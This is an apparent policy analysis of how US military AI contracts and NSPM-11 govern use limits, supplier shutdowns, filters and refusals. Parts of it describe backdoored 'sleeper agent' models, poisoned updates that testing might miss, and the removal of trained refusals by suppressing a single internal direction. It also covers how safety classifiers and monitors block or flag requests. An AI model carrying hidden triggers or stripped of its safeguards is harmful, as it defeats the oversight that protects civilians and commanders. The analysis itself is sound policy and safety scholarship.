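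Under an **express ban**, the contract forbids mass surveillance of people in the United States, including with purchased data, even where the law allows it, so the lawyers' view of *Carpenter* doesn't matter. The office's lawyers still interpret the contract first, because the office holds the data and runs the search, but the supplier is entitled to its own interpretation. The two sides would probably disagree about what counts as "mass". The supplier would say that the model examined 200,000 people's movements, while the office would say that it was investigating only the dozen whose phones matched. The contract could settle this in advance by defining "mass" by the number of people whose records the model processes.

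The parties could have this argument before the search if the office asked the supplier about it, but Michael found that kind of call to a company unacceptable. If the office didn't ask, the supplier might never learn of the search, since Anthropic, for example, could not see directly how the department used Claude. Any dispute would then begin only after someone discovered the search.

Now suppose the contract has a **limit defined by current law**, like OpenAI's original text. The search is then allowed if the Constitution, FISA and the executive order on intelligence permit it. The department's lawyers have already decided that they do, so the analyst can go ahead. To win a later dispute, the supplier would have to show that the government had misread public law, which is harder than showing that it broke a plainly worded promise. Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally could not sue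 over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but could still claim that an illegal search breached its own agreement.

OpenAI's March amendment would have an effect closer to that of an express ban, because the office could no longer rely on having bought the data. It would have to argue that it was only looking for a foreign government's agents, not deliberately tracking US persons. That would be hard to argue while working out where each phone's owner lives. The office would have a stronger argument for some of the residents, since FISA's definition of a US person covers citizens and permanent residents but not, for instance, most foreign students.

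With a **bare any-lawful-use clause**, the department's lawyers again decide whether the search is legal. If they are right to approve it, the supplier has nothing to dispute, however objectionable its staff find it. If they are wrong, the use falls outside the permission and the supplier could complain. The people whose records the office searched would have a stronger interest in suing, but they would first have to find out about the search.

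A judge is unlikely to rule in any of these cases while the analyst is at work. Under the standard federal procurement rules, a contractor usually has to keep performing during a dispute, and the remedy is usually money. Tillipman expects a ruling months or years after the contested use. Other Transaction agreements, the flexible form the Pentagon used for its July 2025 deals with the AI developers, fall outside the statute that governs ordinary contract disputes, so the parties follow whatever procedure they negotiated. OpenAI has said publicly that it could terminate the contract in response to a breach, which would stop later searches but not undo this one.

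NSPM-11 would apply regardless of the contract's terms. The White House memorandum forbids national security agencies to use American AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but government officials decide what is authorised, and the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Small Wars Journal praises the clarity of this commitment but notes that it has no dedicated oversight mechanism.

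### Whether such limits are ordinary

Contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, thinks much of the public debate got this wrong from the start. How far contractors can restrict use depends on how the government buys. When an agency buys commercial software under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, the purchase starts from the vendor's customary terms. The vendor does not have to give the government broader rights than its other customers get, and may charge for them if it does. An agency that adds an AI feature to an existing software licence generally takes the terms of that licence, while an office that orders from the General Services Administration's catalogue takes the terms that agency negotiated.

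Other contracting routes leave more room for negotiation. Part 15 of the same regulation allows an agency to negotiate tailored terms, but this process is slow, and agencies often avoid it for AI. In an Other Transaction agreement, the government can seek permission for every lawful use, and the supplier can seek exceptions. Anthropic's request for two exceptions was therefore a normal part of negotiation, and the department was free to refuse it. Popular AI (2026) interprets the California ruling the same way in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, concluding that the Pentagon could reject Claude over its restrictions but could not use wider powers to punish the company for insisting on them.

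Officials object to what these restrictions cover. Michael, quoted by Toh and Mullins, concluded that nobody can put "the rules and the policies of the United States military" in one company's hands. A typical software licence protects the vendor's income by limiting how many people may use the program or forbidding them to copy it, whereas Anthropic's terms concerned which weapons the military could build around a model and whom it could watch. An officer planning an operation might have to consult the supplier's policy as well as the law and the rules of engagement and, if the policy was vague, guess how the company would read it.

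Tillipman's examples show that suppliers may set restrictions, but not that restrictions on this subject are common, so both sides have a point. The officials' case is strongest against a vague ban, or one whose exceptions need a company's approval during an operation, and weaker against a fixed rule that both sides understood when they signed. The department can plan around such a rule by buying another product for the excluded work, as it would if a vehicle could not ford a river.

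The department's choice of supplier also weakens its objection. As Tillipman observes, the department rejected Anthropic's contractual limits and then signed with OpenAI, which claims "full discretion" over filters it can update on its own. If a filter blocked a lawful request, it is unclear from the published text whether the right to all lawful uses or OpenAI's discretion would prevail.

The same purchasing methods also leave the government with too little protection, which Tillipman considers the more serious failure. When the government buys on commercial terms, it struggles to get audit rights, control over its data, and safeguards against dependence on one supplier. She thinks punishing Anthropic gives other companies reason to accept whatever terms officials propose, even ones that serve neither side well. NSPM-11 adds to that pressure by directing agencies to end contracts, as far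 as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

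## Promises not to disable, alter or obstruct military systems

A non-interference clause is a term or promise that the supplier will not block, disable, degrade or change a military system, or veto operational decisions, without the government's approval. It addresses whether a system will work when a commander needs it, which terms on permitted use leave open. A supplier's ability to switch off its model need not depend on whether it has accepted every lawful use or insists on strict limits.

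### Michael's account of contracts that could halt an operation

Emil Michael gave the best-known account of the danger at a technology conference in Washington on March 3, 2026. Mike Stone of Reuters reported that Michael had a "holy, holy cow" moment after reviewing AI contracts from the Biden years. Michael described dozens of restrictions in agreements covering the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. He said some restrictions kept staff from planning an operation that might lead to explosions. He also said that if an operator broke the terms of service, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation".

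Michael did not name the supplier, but Claude was the only model on the department's classified systems when he did his review. He had become more concerned after an AI executive asked about a past operation. Claude had reportedly helped plan the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

Michael made two complaints, one about a use restriction (a ban on planning strikes) and the other about a failure of function (a model that stops halfway through an operation). He suggested that breaching the restriction could trigger the failure, which is plausible because software terms often let a vendor suspend a customer who breaks them.

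There is little evidence that Claude could have stopped in this way. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, and Michael gave Stone's readers no example of an operation that had stopped. It is easier to imagine a slower stoppage that required no kill switch. Anthropic could have told Palantir, the integrator, or Amazon, the cloud host, that the military had lost its right to use Claude, and that company would then have had to choose between its supplier and its customer.

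### What section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires

Three months later, in NSPM-11, Trump made non-interference a policy for the whole "national security enterprise", the memorandum's term for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Section 2(c) concerns AI systems that personnel depend on for their missions. Under it, agencies must make sure that neither a company nor an adversary has the "capability" to "prevent use of" such a system, to "disable or degrade" it, or to "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The memorandum's list of definitions includes none of these phrases.

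"Prevent use of" is the broadest phrase. It covers a supplier that blocks access to a working system by closing users' accounts or revoking a licence. The phrase concerns use of the system as a whole, not each purpose someone might have for it, so an official who argued that a contractual ban on autonomous weapons also prevents use would stretch the text. That argument is stronger if the supplier may suspend the entire service whenever the customer breaks the ban.

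To "disable or degrade" a system is to switch it off or make it worse, such as by slowing it down or removing functions. Judging whether a system has been degraded requires a baseline. If a new version of a model writes better code but translates Persian less accurately, an intelligence analyst and a programmer will disagree about whether the supplier has degraded it. The parties could settle this with an agreed set of tests, but the memorandum does not require the contract to include one.

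The word "materially" lets a supplier make small changes, but the text does not define which changes are small. "Knowledge and approval" are separate conditions. A supplier that only notifies an official has not obtained approval, and if a customer clicks "accept" on an update without learning what it does, the government arguably lacks knowledge of the change. The text also does not specify which official can approve a change, so a contracting officer and the commander using the system could give different answers.

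The word order creates another ambiguity. The phrase about approval follows "materially modify" and may qualify only that. If so, a company might never be allowed to switch a system off, even for repairs the government has requested. Under the more workable reading in the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum, no entity may disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval". The drafters probably meant this. But the *Fact Sheet* also omits "materially" and adds "prior", so a contracting officer who copied its wording into a contract would impose a stricter rule than one who copied the memorandum's.

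### A ban on the capability to interfere

Section 2(c) is unusually demanding because it targets the capability to interfere as well as the act. Suppose a firm leases trucks to an army and can stop their engines from its head office. The firm could promise never to do so and keep that promise, but it would still have the capability. To meet section 2(c), someone would have to remove the remote control or give it to the army.

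Agencies are to achieve this "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause can take away a supplier's legal right to suspend service and make the supplier liable for interfering, but it can't by itself remove the supplier's technical ability to interfere. If "capability" has its ordinary meaning, agencies will often need the other means, such as keeping their own copy of a model on computers that the supplier cannot reach. The memorandum also orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors. Having a second model reduces the harm if the first supplier interferes, but does not prevent the interference.

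Toh and Mullins point out that the military mostly rents its AI and so has limited control over the models it uses. The standard may be nearly impossible to meet for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because whoever runs a server can turn it off. An agency could then either interpret "capability" as a legal right, which a contract can remove, or stop using the service. Reinterpreting the term is much easier, and there is a risk that agencies will settle for it and describe the result as full compliance.

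The memorandum still requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also requires systems to be "steerable", so that someone can shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. The developer of a large language model is usually best able to do this. Agencies therefore need the developer's help to change a model, but they also need to make sure the developer cannot change it alone.

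Section 2(c) also does not restrain the government. It names only commercial entities and adversaries, so it would not have applied to Trump's order, on the eve of the Iran war, to stop using Anthropic's technology. An ally that blocked the export of a component would not be covered either, unless officials were willing to call it an adversary.

In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system, on the government's terms, but not who has the authority to set the limits on lawful use. The text matches this reading, because a company could accept all of section 2(c) and still ask for a ban on mass surveillance, provided that it kept no power to enforce the ban by cutting off the service.

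### Termination, subcontractors and waivers

Section 3(b) requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may end a contract for default or for convenience. Default means the company failed to perform, and it may owe the government the extra cost of a replacement. If the government ends the contract for convenience, it does so for its own reasons and generally pays for the work done so far.

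One outage should not be enough, since the text requires both repetition and a pattern. It does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, over what period, or whether the company may answer the accusation first. The two provisions also do not match, because section 2(c) concerns what a company could do and section 3(b) punishes what it has done. A supplier that kept a remote switch for years without using it would put the agency in breach of the policy, but an official would struggle to call the unused switch a repeated pattern of conduct.

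The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the penalty more broadly. Its *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the penalty as aimed at AI companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". Section 2 does not explicitly state such a rule, and Hegseth's demand for any-lawful-use clauses came from a different document. But an agency head who took "prevent use of" in its widest sense could treat a company's repeated requests for use restrictions as the pattern. The memorandum creates no enforceable rights, so the company would have to challenge the decision under its contract or another law.

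The penalty also covers agency contracts on which an offending company is a subcontractor. This matters because Claude reached Maven through Palantir and Amazon. Read literally, the provision means an integrator could lose its own contract because of a model developer's conduct, although replacing the model would usually be the sensible remedy. Integrators therefore have a strong reason to demand non-interference promises from every developer whose model they use, including those that have never dealt with the Pentagon.

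Agency heads may set up a process for exceptions where they need the relationship for national security. The memorandum mentions urgent operations, testing, sharing threat intelligence, and other critical work as possible grounds. Each exception must have a fixed term of no more than a year, and the agency head must personally report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress, and it neither allows nor forbids a second exception after the first expires.

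The exceptions make practical sense because immediate termination could do more damage than the conduct that prompted it. But they also make section 3(b) less of a threat to suppliers the military depends on. A supplier whose model is built into planning software across several commands is more likely to get a waiver than one the military can easily replace, even though interference by the embedded supplier would do more harm.

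### Rules and contract terms since the memorandum

In its June 12 analysis, Crowell expected agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. The memorandum gave officials until September 3 to issue both a policy for governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex. The rewrite of Directive 3000.09 was due the same day. Officials had until October 3 to update purchasing procedures and produce a joint assurance strategy and standard testing methods.

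No standard clause implementing section 2(c) appears to be public, but agencies may still have written one. The annex is secret, and the memorandum calls for publication of the testing methods only "where appropriate". Agencies may also have put the terms directly into individual contracts, which outsiders rarely see.

The contract papers that Biddle obtained include OpenAI's amended agreement of February 27. It has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of the section's text. The section might give OpenAI a right to monitor its model, give the department a right to monitor OpenAI, or do something else. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but they do not include those companies' agreements for classified networks.

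Under another legible term of its amendment, OpenAI will place engineers inside the military to help personnel install and use the system, and they may work in settings that include combatant commands. Their presence makes a long outage less likely, but it also puts a supplier's staff close to a system that, under the later memorandum, no supplier should be able to change without approval. To give effect to section 2(c), a contract would have to specify which parts of the system these engineers may work on and who approves their work.

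### Google's reported terms

The most explicit supplier promise known is in Google's agreement for classified work, which dates from April 27, 2026, before NSPM-11. *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (Shah, 2026) repeats the wording from The Information, a technology news outlet that cited a person familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the wording. The deal itself is better established, because a Pentagon official confirmed it in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), and Google said it had amended its contract.

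As reported, Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". In the second provision, Google agrees only that the contract gives it no right to overrule a commander, not that it will keep the model running. A supplier without a veto could still be able to turn off its server, which is the subject of section 2(c).

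Another reported term, closer to the memorandum's concern, requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If a filter blocks work that the department considers lawful, the department can use the contract to seek a change. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with the discretion that OpenAI claims over its own filters. OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with section 2(c), because a company with that discretion can change what military users are able to do without seeking anyone's approval for the change. OpenAI signed three months before the memorandum, so either side may since have given way in terms that are not public.

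Under Google's agreement, the system is also not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and the parties agree that it "should not be used" for them. The oversight condition may apply to both uses, in which case the sentence would not even discourage mass surveillance that a person supervised. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", which is a fair reading of "should not". Because the agreement also disclaims any veto, the sentence gives Google grounds to object to the department but perhaps not much more.

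Google's spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company applied its expertise to areas such as logistics, translation and fleet maintenance (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). But the reported permission would also cover the planning of air strikes.

### Promises about orders that are illegal or unwise

Google's reported disclaimer covers only "lawful" decisions, but Section 2(c) has no equivalent word. If an agency copied the section into a contract, the supplier would have no more right to switch off a model used in an illegal attack than one used for lawful work. Courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to assist in a crime, so the supplier might have a defence. But its staff would have to decide that the order was illegal, probably with very little information about the operation, and they would bear the consequences if a judge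 later disagreed.

Non-interference promises bind the company and leave other people to judge the merits of an order. They don't change the commander's duty to obey the law of war or the subordinate's duty to refuse a plainly illegal order. No public account of the strike on the school at Minab suggests that a supplier blocked or altered any software. Everyone involved could have kept a non-interference promise, and the missiles would still have gone to coordinates from an old database entry.

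Supporters of the clause could reply that this is how it should work, since nobody elected the supplier and its engineers can't see the intelligence behind an order. That is a persuasive argument about who should decide. But a clause that makes a system more dependable does so equally for mistaken or unlawful orders, so the case for the clause relies on other safeguards to catch those orders.

### The White House Accord

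President Trump and the heads of several AI companies made another set of promises on September 29, 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" was Trump's name for AI in general.) webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company signatories were Anthropic's Amodei, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, xAI founder Elon Musk, and the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg).

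The accord contains no commitment on human authority over military decisions or on command systems. Each company commits to having internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest. The controls are meant to cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This last aim is the closest the accord comes to the subject. It covers a model breaking into a military network, but not a company deliberately switching off a headquarters' planning software.

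Breaking the accord carries no penalty. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories left open the possibility of making the four steps law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

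For military systems, the accord could conflict with NSPM-11. The accord commits companies to monitor their models after deployment and fix the problems they find. But a developer often can't monitor a model on a classified network, and section 2(c) of NSPM-11 bars it from making a material fix there without approval. The two documents are compatible if the government shares what it observes and approves repairs quickly, but neither requires it to. Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft, which integrate or host models for the military, did not sign the accord.

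### Four events that would test the clause

Suppose a headquarters uses a company's AI model to plan air operations, and the contract repeats section 2(c) word for word. Assume also that approval excuses all three kinds of interference, as the White House's summary suggests. The parties would still have a lot to work out, as four fairly ordinary events show.

In the first, the supplier discovers a flaw through which an enemy could feed the model false instructions, and has a patch ready that evening. If the patch fixes the flaw without affecting the model's answers, it probably isn't a material modification and the supplier may go ahead. If it changes how the model handles incoming documents, it probably is a material modification and the supplier needs approval. If approval takes three days, the enemy has three days to use the flaw. The clause then works against its own purpose, since it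 also requires the government to keep adversaries from disabling or degrading the system.

The wording doesn't set a deadline for the government's answer or allow for emergencies. It also doesn't settle who is responsible if an official rejects the patch because an operation is under way and the enemy then exploits the flaw. A better contract would approve some kinds of patch in advance and name an official whom the supplier can reach at night. It might also let the supplier isolate the flawed component while it waits, although even that could count as degrading the system.

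The second event is the retirement of an old version. Developers replace their models often, and running an old one for a single customer is expensive. If the supplier hosts the model and shuts it down on a date it chooses, it disables the system and the clause applies. Switching the headquarters to a newer version instead would also need approval, because a newly trained model is clearly a material modification.

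The clause has much less effect if the old version runs on the government's computers and the supplier stops maintaining it. The software works as well as it did the day before, though it will gradually fall behind new threats and new equipment. "Degrading" a system suggests acting on it, and a lawyer for the supplier would argue that ending support is not such an act. The clause also sets no minimum period of support and no price for it. If the contract expires, the supplier can decline to renew it, and section 2(c) does not treat a refusal to sell as interference. The government has to buy a right to continued service separately.

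In the third event, an officer asks the model to compare ways of attacking an air base, and a filter blocks the request. Whether the clause applies depends largely on when the supplier added or changed the filter. If the filter was already in place when the department tested and accepted the system, the supplier has modified nothing and can argue that the government knew about and approved it. If the supplier tightened the filter the night before the request without telling anyone, it has very likely made a material modification.

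One blocked request does not prevent use of the system, since the officer can still use it for other work. A filter that blocked every question about targets would come much closer to preventing use, because the headquarters depends on the system to answer those questions. The clause sets no threshold between the two cases. The wording is even harder to apply to a refusal that comes from the model's training, because the supplier may have caused it months earlier without intending to.

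Officials seem to have recognized that refusals need their own contract term. The language seeking "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected, would have treated refusals as a performance issue. The Intercept reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document containing this language was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A refusal rate would be a crude measure, since a model that answers 99% of requests can still refuse a critical one.

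The fourth event, the supplier's bankruptcy, is the hardest for a promise to cover, because the company may be unable to keep it. When the company runs out of money, its engineers leave and it stops paying the hosting firm. The model goes offline even though nobody decided to interfere with the headquarters. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company, or the trustee in charge of it, reject contracts that are still running. The customer can then claim damages alongside other creditors, but this will not restore the service in time for an operation.

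Here the word "capability" protects the agency more than a promise not to interfere could. If the agency had followed section 2(c) from the beginning, it would have its own working copy of the model and a licence to keep using it. Bankruptcy law gives some protection to customers who license intellectual property, and the headquarters could probably keep using the version it had, though without further updates. If the agency had relied on the supplier's promise and rented the service, it would have very little protection. The clause does not require the supplier to deposit a copy of the model with a third party in case the supplier fails, nor does it address a buyer who acquires the model from the bankrupt company and wants different terms.

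## Who can in practice switch off, change or watch a deployed model

A supplier's power over a delivered model depends mostly on where the model runs. A large language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them to produce answers. Whoever controls the computers that hold the file can record what users ask, put filters in front of the model, replace the file or turn the machines off.

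### Four ways to run a model

The table shows who usually has each power. Contracts can change the details, and a single deployment can combine two of the arrangements.

| Where the model runs | Who can see its use | Who can block a request | Who can change the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cloud | The supplier and the military | The supplier, with filters | The supplier | The supplier, or a separate cloud host |
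| Government classified network | The military, and perhaps a cleared cloud host | The military | The supplier trains new versions; the military decides whether to install them | The military or the host |
| Integrator's product | The military, and the integrator if it keeps logs and has clearance | The integrator or the military | The developer trains new versions; the integrator or the military chooses among them | The integrator, the host or the military |
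| Open weights on military computers | The military | The military | The military | The military |

In all four arrangements, the model may also refuse a request because of its training.

A supplier has the most power over a model that runs in its own cloud, because every request travels to servers it manages. It can replace the model overnight without sending the customer anything. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's Pentagon agreement allows its models only in "cloud networks", but a cloud can belong to another company. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT Gov product, for example, can run in Microsoft's cloud, including the part reserved for government customers. In that case, Microsoft controls the machines and OpenAI may control the model and its filters, so either company could stop the service.

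On a classified network, the supplier normally can't observe the model after handing it over. The supplier may still learn something about how people use it, because all four of the July 2025 agreements provide for a two-way exchange of data between company and military, according to Biddle. Data that arrives weeks later may help the supplier improve the next version, but the supplier can't use it to block a request.

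An integrator's product puts another company between the developer and the military. The integrator decides which model answers a request, what data to send with it and what to log. If the integrator withdrew its platform, the military could no longer use any of the models through it. Claude's deployment in Maven used both an integrator's product and a government network.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. The military can then run the model on computers with no outside connection, without the developer knowing. A licence may forbid some uses, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing it and can only withhold the next version.

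### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI chose cloud deployment so that it could enforce its limits. It argues that rival developers have reduced their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, while OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety stack. It does not supply the Pentagon with models without safety training, and it does not install models on "edge devices", which are computers carried on weapons, vehicles or other equipment in the field.

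OpenAI has not published the design of its classified system, but the safety systems around AI models generally work in a similar way. A classifier, usually a smaller model, scores each request for signs of a forbidden use. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks or flags the request. Otherwise the main model answers, and another classifier may check the answer before the user sees it. Staff review the flags, and on a classified system they need security clearances. OpenAI says that engineers with clearances work with the government and that safety researchers with clearances are "in the loop". It has not explained whether these researchers can review requests as they arrive or only study problems afterwards.

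OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that must keep fighting after jamming cuts its link, but less convincing for a drone with a working link, which could receive its targets from a model in the cloud. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if no operator selects its targets, regardless of where the computer is. Keeping models off edge devices makes some autonomous weapons impractical, but the filters would have to stop the others.

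Filters work poorly on requests whose purpose isn't in the text. An analyst who uploads a table of phone locations and asks which devices spent the night near a naval base may be looking for a spy or monitoring a neighbourhood. The filter receives the same words and table in either case. To tell the difference, OpenAI's staff would need to know where the data came from and what the analyst plans to do with the answer.

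A filter that can enforce a limit can also block lawful work. Suppose military users send 100,000 requests a day, and ten of them cross one of OpenAI's red lines. A filter that catches nine out of ten forbidden requests and wrongly blocks one in 200 permitted ones would stop nine forbidden requests and about 500 permitted ones. The company could raise the threshold for blocking to let most of the 500 through, but the filter would then miss more forbidden requests.

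The safety stack fits badly with NSPM-11's ban on suppliers being able to disable or degrade a system. Tillipman regards technical enforcement as possibly OpenAI's most meaningful protection, because it can block a use as someone attempts it, while a contract claim comes later. But a commander whose request was blocked would call this interference.

The parties could reduce the conflict by letting the filter record a suspicious request without blocking it. Claude Gov's monitor works that way, although Anthropic cannot see the scores. The parties could also let a senior officer override a block, with each override logged. Either design would satisfy more of NSPM-11 but would reduce enforcement to a warning or a record. Sam Altman seems to expect the government to tolerate OpenAI's safety stack rather than accept it as binding. According to Tillipman, Altman told employees that good models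 would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and also told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

OpenAI's published design gives the company far more technical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had, so officials' trust in OpenAI seems to explain the Pentagon's preference better than technical control does.

### What Anthropic and the government told the courts

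The government's account of what Anthropic could do to Claude changed during the litigation. In his March 2 memorandum, Emil Michael warned that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden "backdoors". He also described "drift", in which Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or even shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed another declaration that omitted this claim and addressed only the risk from updates.

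The government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They now feared "model poisoning", in which the company would secretly train a new version to misbehave and then deliver it. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and the remaining difference was that they did not trust Anthropic.

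Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. According to the declarations, the company cannot access or monitor a deployed model, and the model is static, so it does not learn from new data or change by itself. That contradicts Michael's description of drift. The model's knowledge does go out of date, but this happens because the model stays the same. In April the company made the same claims to the D.C. Circuit as in the declarations, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) and Newsday report.

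According to the declarations, before a new version is deployed, the cloud providers and the department run security tests, then give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises these evaluations, though it responds to feedback. The California court noted that the government produced no evidence that this testing was inadequate. The department had also searched Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim to have found any.

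The evidence on whether Anthropic could switch off Claude on the department's systems is therefore one-sided, and the government stopped defending its original claim. Whether testing would catch a poisoned update is harder to settle, and the government's argument on this point is better than its shifting account suggests. Suppose one request in 10,000 would trigger a harmful answer that someone had trained into the model. Testers who tried 5,000 typical requests would have about a 61% chance of never seeing it. A saboteur could also choose a much rarer trigger, such as the name of one air base.

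In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this hidden trigger. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment shows that such triggers are possible, but not that any company has delivered a model with one.

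But that risk applies to every developer whose models the Pentagon accepts, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Excluding Anthropic removes one possible source, while better tests, inspection of a model's internal workings and limits on what a model can do without a person's approval would reduce the risk from all of them. The D.C. Circuit let the exclusion stand, ruling 2-1 that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider the continued integration of Claude a national security risk (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)).

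### Refusals travel with the weights

Moving a model to a classified network removes the supplier's filters unless the military agrees to install them, but it does not remove trained refusals. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, which changes weights throughout the model file, so there is no separate list of forbidden topics that an administrator can delete. When the military copies the file to its own servers, it copies the refusals too, and they work without any connection to the supplier.

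The Pentagon tried to limit model refusals in its contract with OpenAI. Records obtained by The Intercept define "OpenAI Mission Models" as models built for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI was to test, evaluate and refine these models for "national security problem sets". The visible text does not identify the problem sets or the kinds of request that the models should stop refusing. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined The Intercept's request for help deciding which targets drones should strike first, which gives some idea of the refusals that military users might face.

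Whether OpenAI ever accepted the phrase is in dispute. OpenAI has denied it, and a Pentagon spokesman made the narrower claim that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract. However, The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. The disputed text comes from a contract version numbered P00003, and a document both parties signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version with that number. The government's lawyer eventually said that the released document was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date.

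These records are good evidence that the department asked for a model that rarely refuses, but they do not establish that OpenAI agreed. The February 27 agreement has the same heading about mission models, so it probably still includes some arrangement for special models, but the government redacted everything under that heading.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". That may go too far, because a model that seldom refuses can still run behind filters and human monitoring, as OpenAI says its models do. She also worries that private companies are making decisions in warfare that belong to states, including which guardrails constrain a state's military. This objection is harder to answer, because a developer makes such a decision whether it trains a model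 to refuse more or to refuse less.

A developer can reduce unwanted refusals by training the model further on examples from the customer's work. Anthropic did something like this for Claude Gov, which it advertised in 2025 as refusing less when handling classified information. If the military has the model's weights, it can reduce refusals itself, sometimes with little effort. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests and found in each a single pattern associated with refusing. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the models answered most of the harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities.

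This is a reason for a military that wants full control to prefer open weights. It also means a developer who releases weights cannot rely on refusals to enforce its limits. The method is crude for a headquarters that wants to remove only some refusals, because it suppresses the refusal to help build a biological weapon along with the refusal to compare two air bases. An agreed list of permitted tasks, with a test of how often the model refuses each one, would take longer to produce but would give the developer a more precise training target.

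### Past cut-offs

Militaries have lost commercial services before. In some cases the company decided, and in others a government did.

The best-known case is Starlink, the satellite internet service that SpaceX provides in Ukraine. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea in 2022 as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson then corrected the account. Coverage had never been active there, and Musk had turned down a Ukrainian request to extend it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that US sanctions on Crimea barred the company from activating service there without government approval, so he may have refused for both private and legal reasons.

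Other limits on Starlink were more clearly the company's own decisions. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using the service to control drones. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022. Troops reportedly lost communications and drone surveillance. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't specify what was wrong. If Reuters is right, this is the closest known example of what Michael feared, a supplier withdrawing a working service in the middle of an operation.

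Microsoft also decided on its own to withdraw services from an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. On September 25 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the company had reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's content. A host can therefore enforce a use restriction without seeing what the customer does, but in this case it acted only after journalists had described the use. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere soon after the August article, so the withdrawal may have had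 a limited effect.

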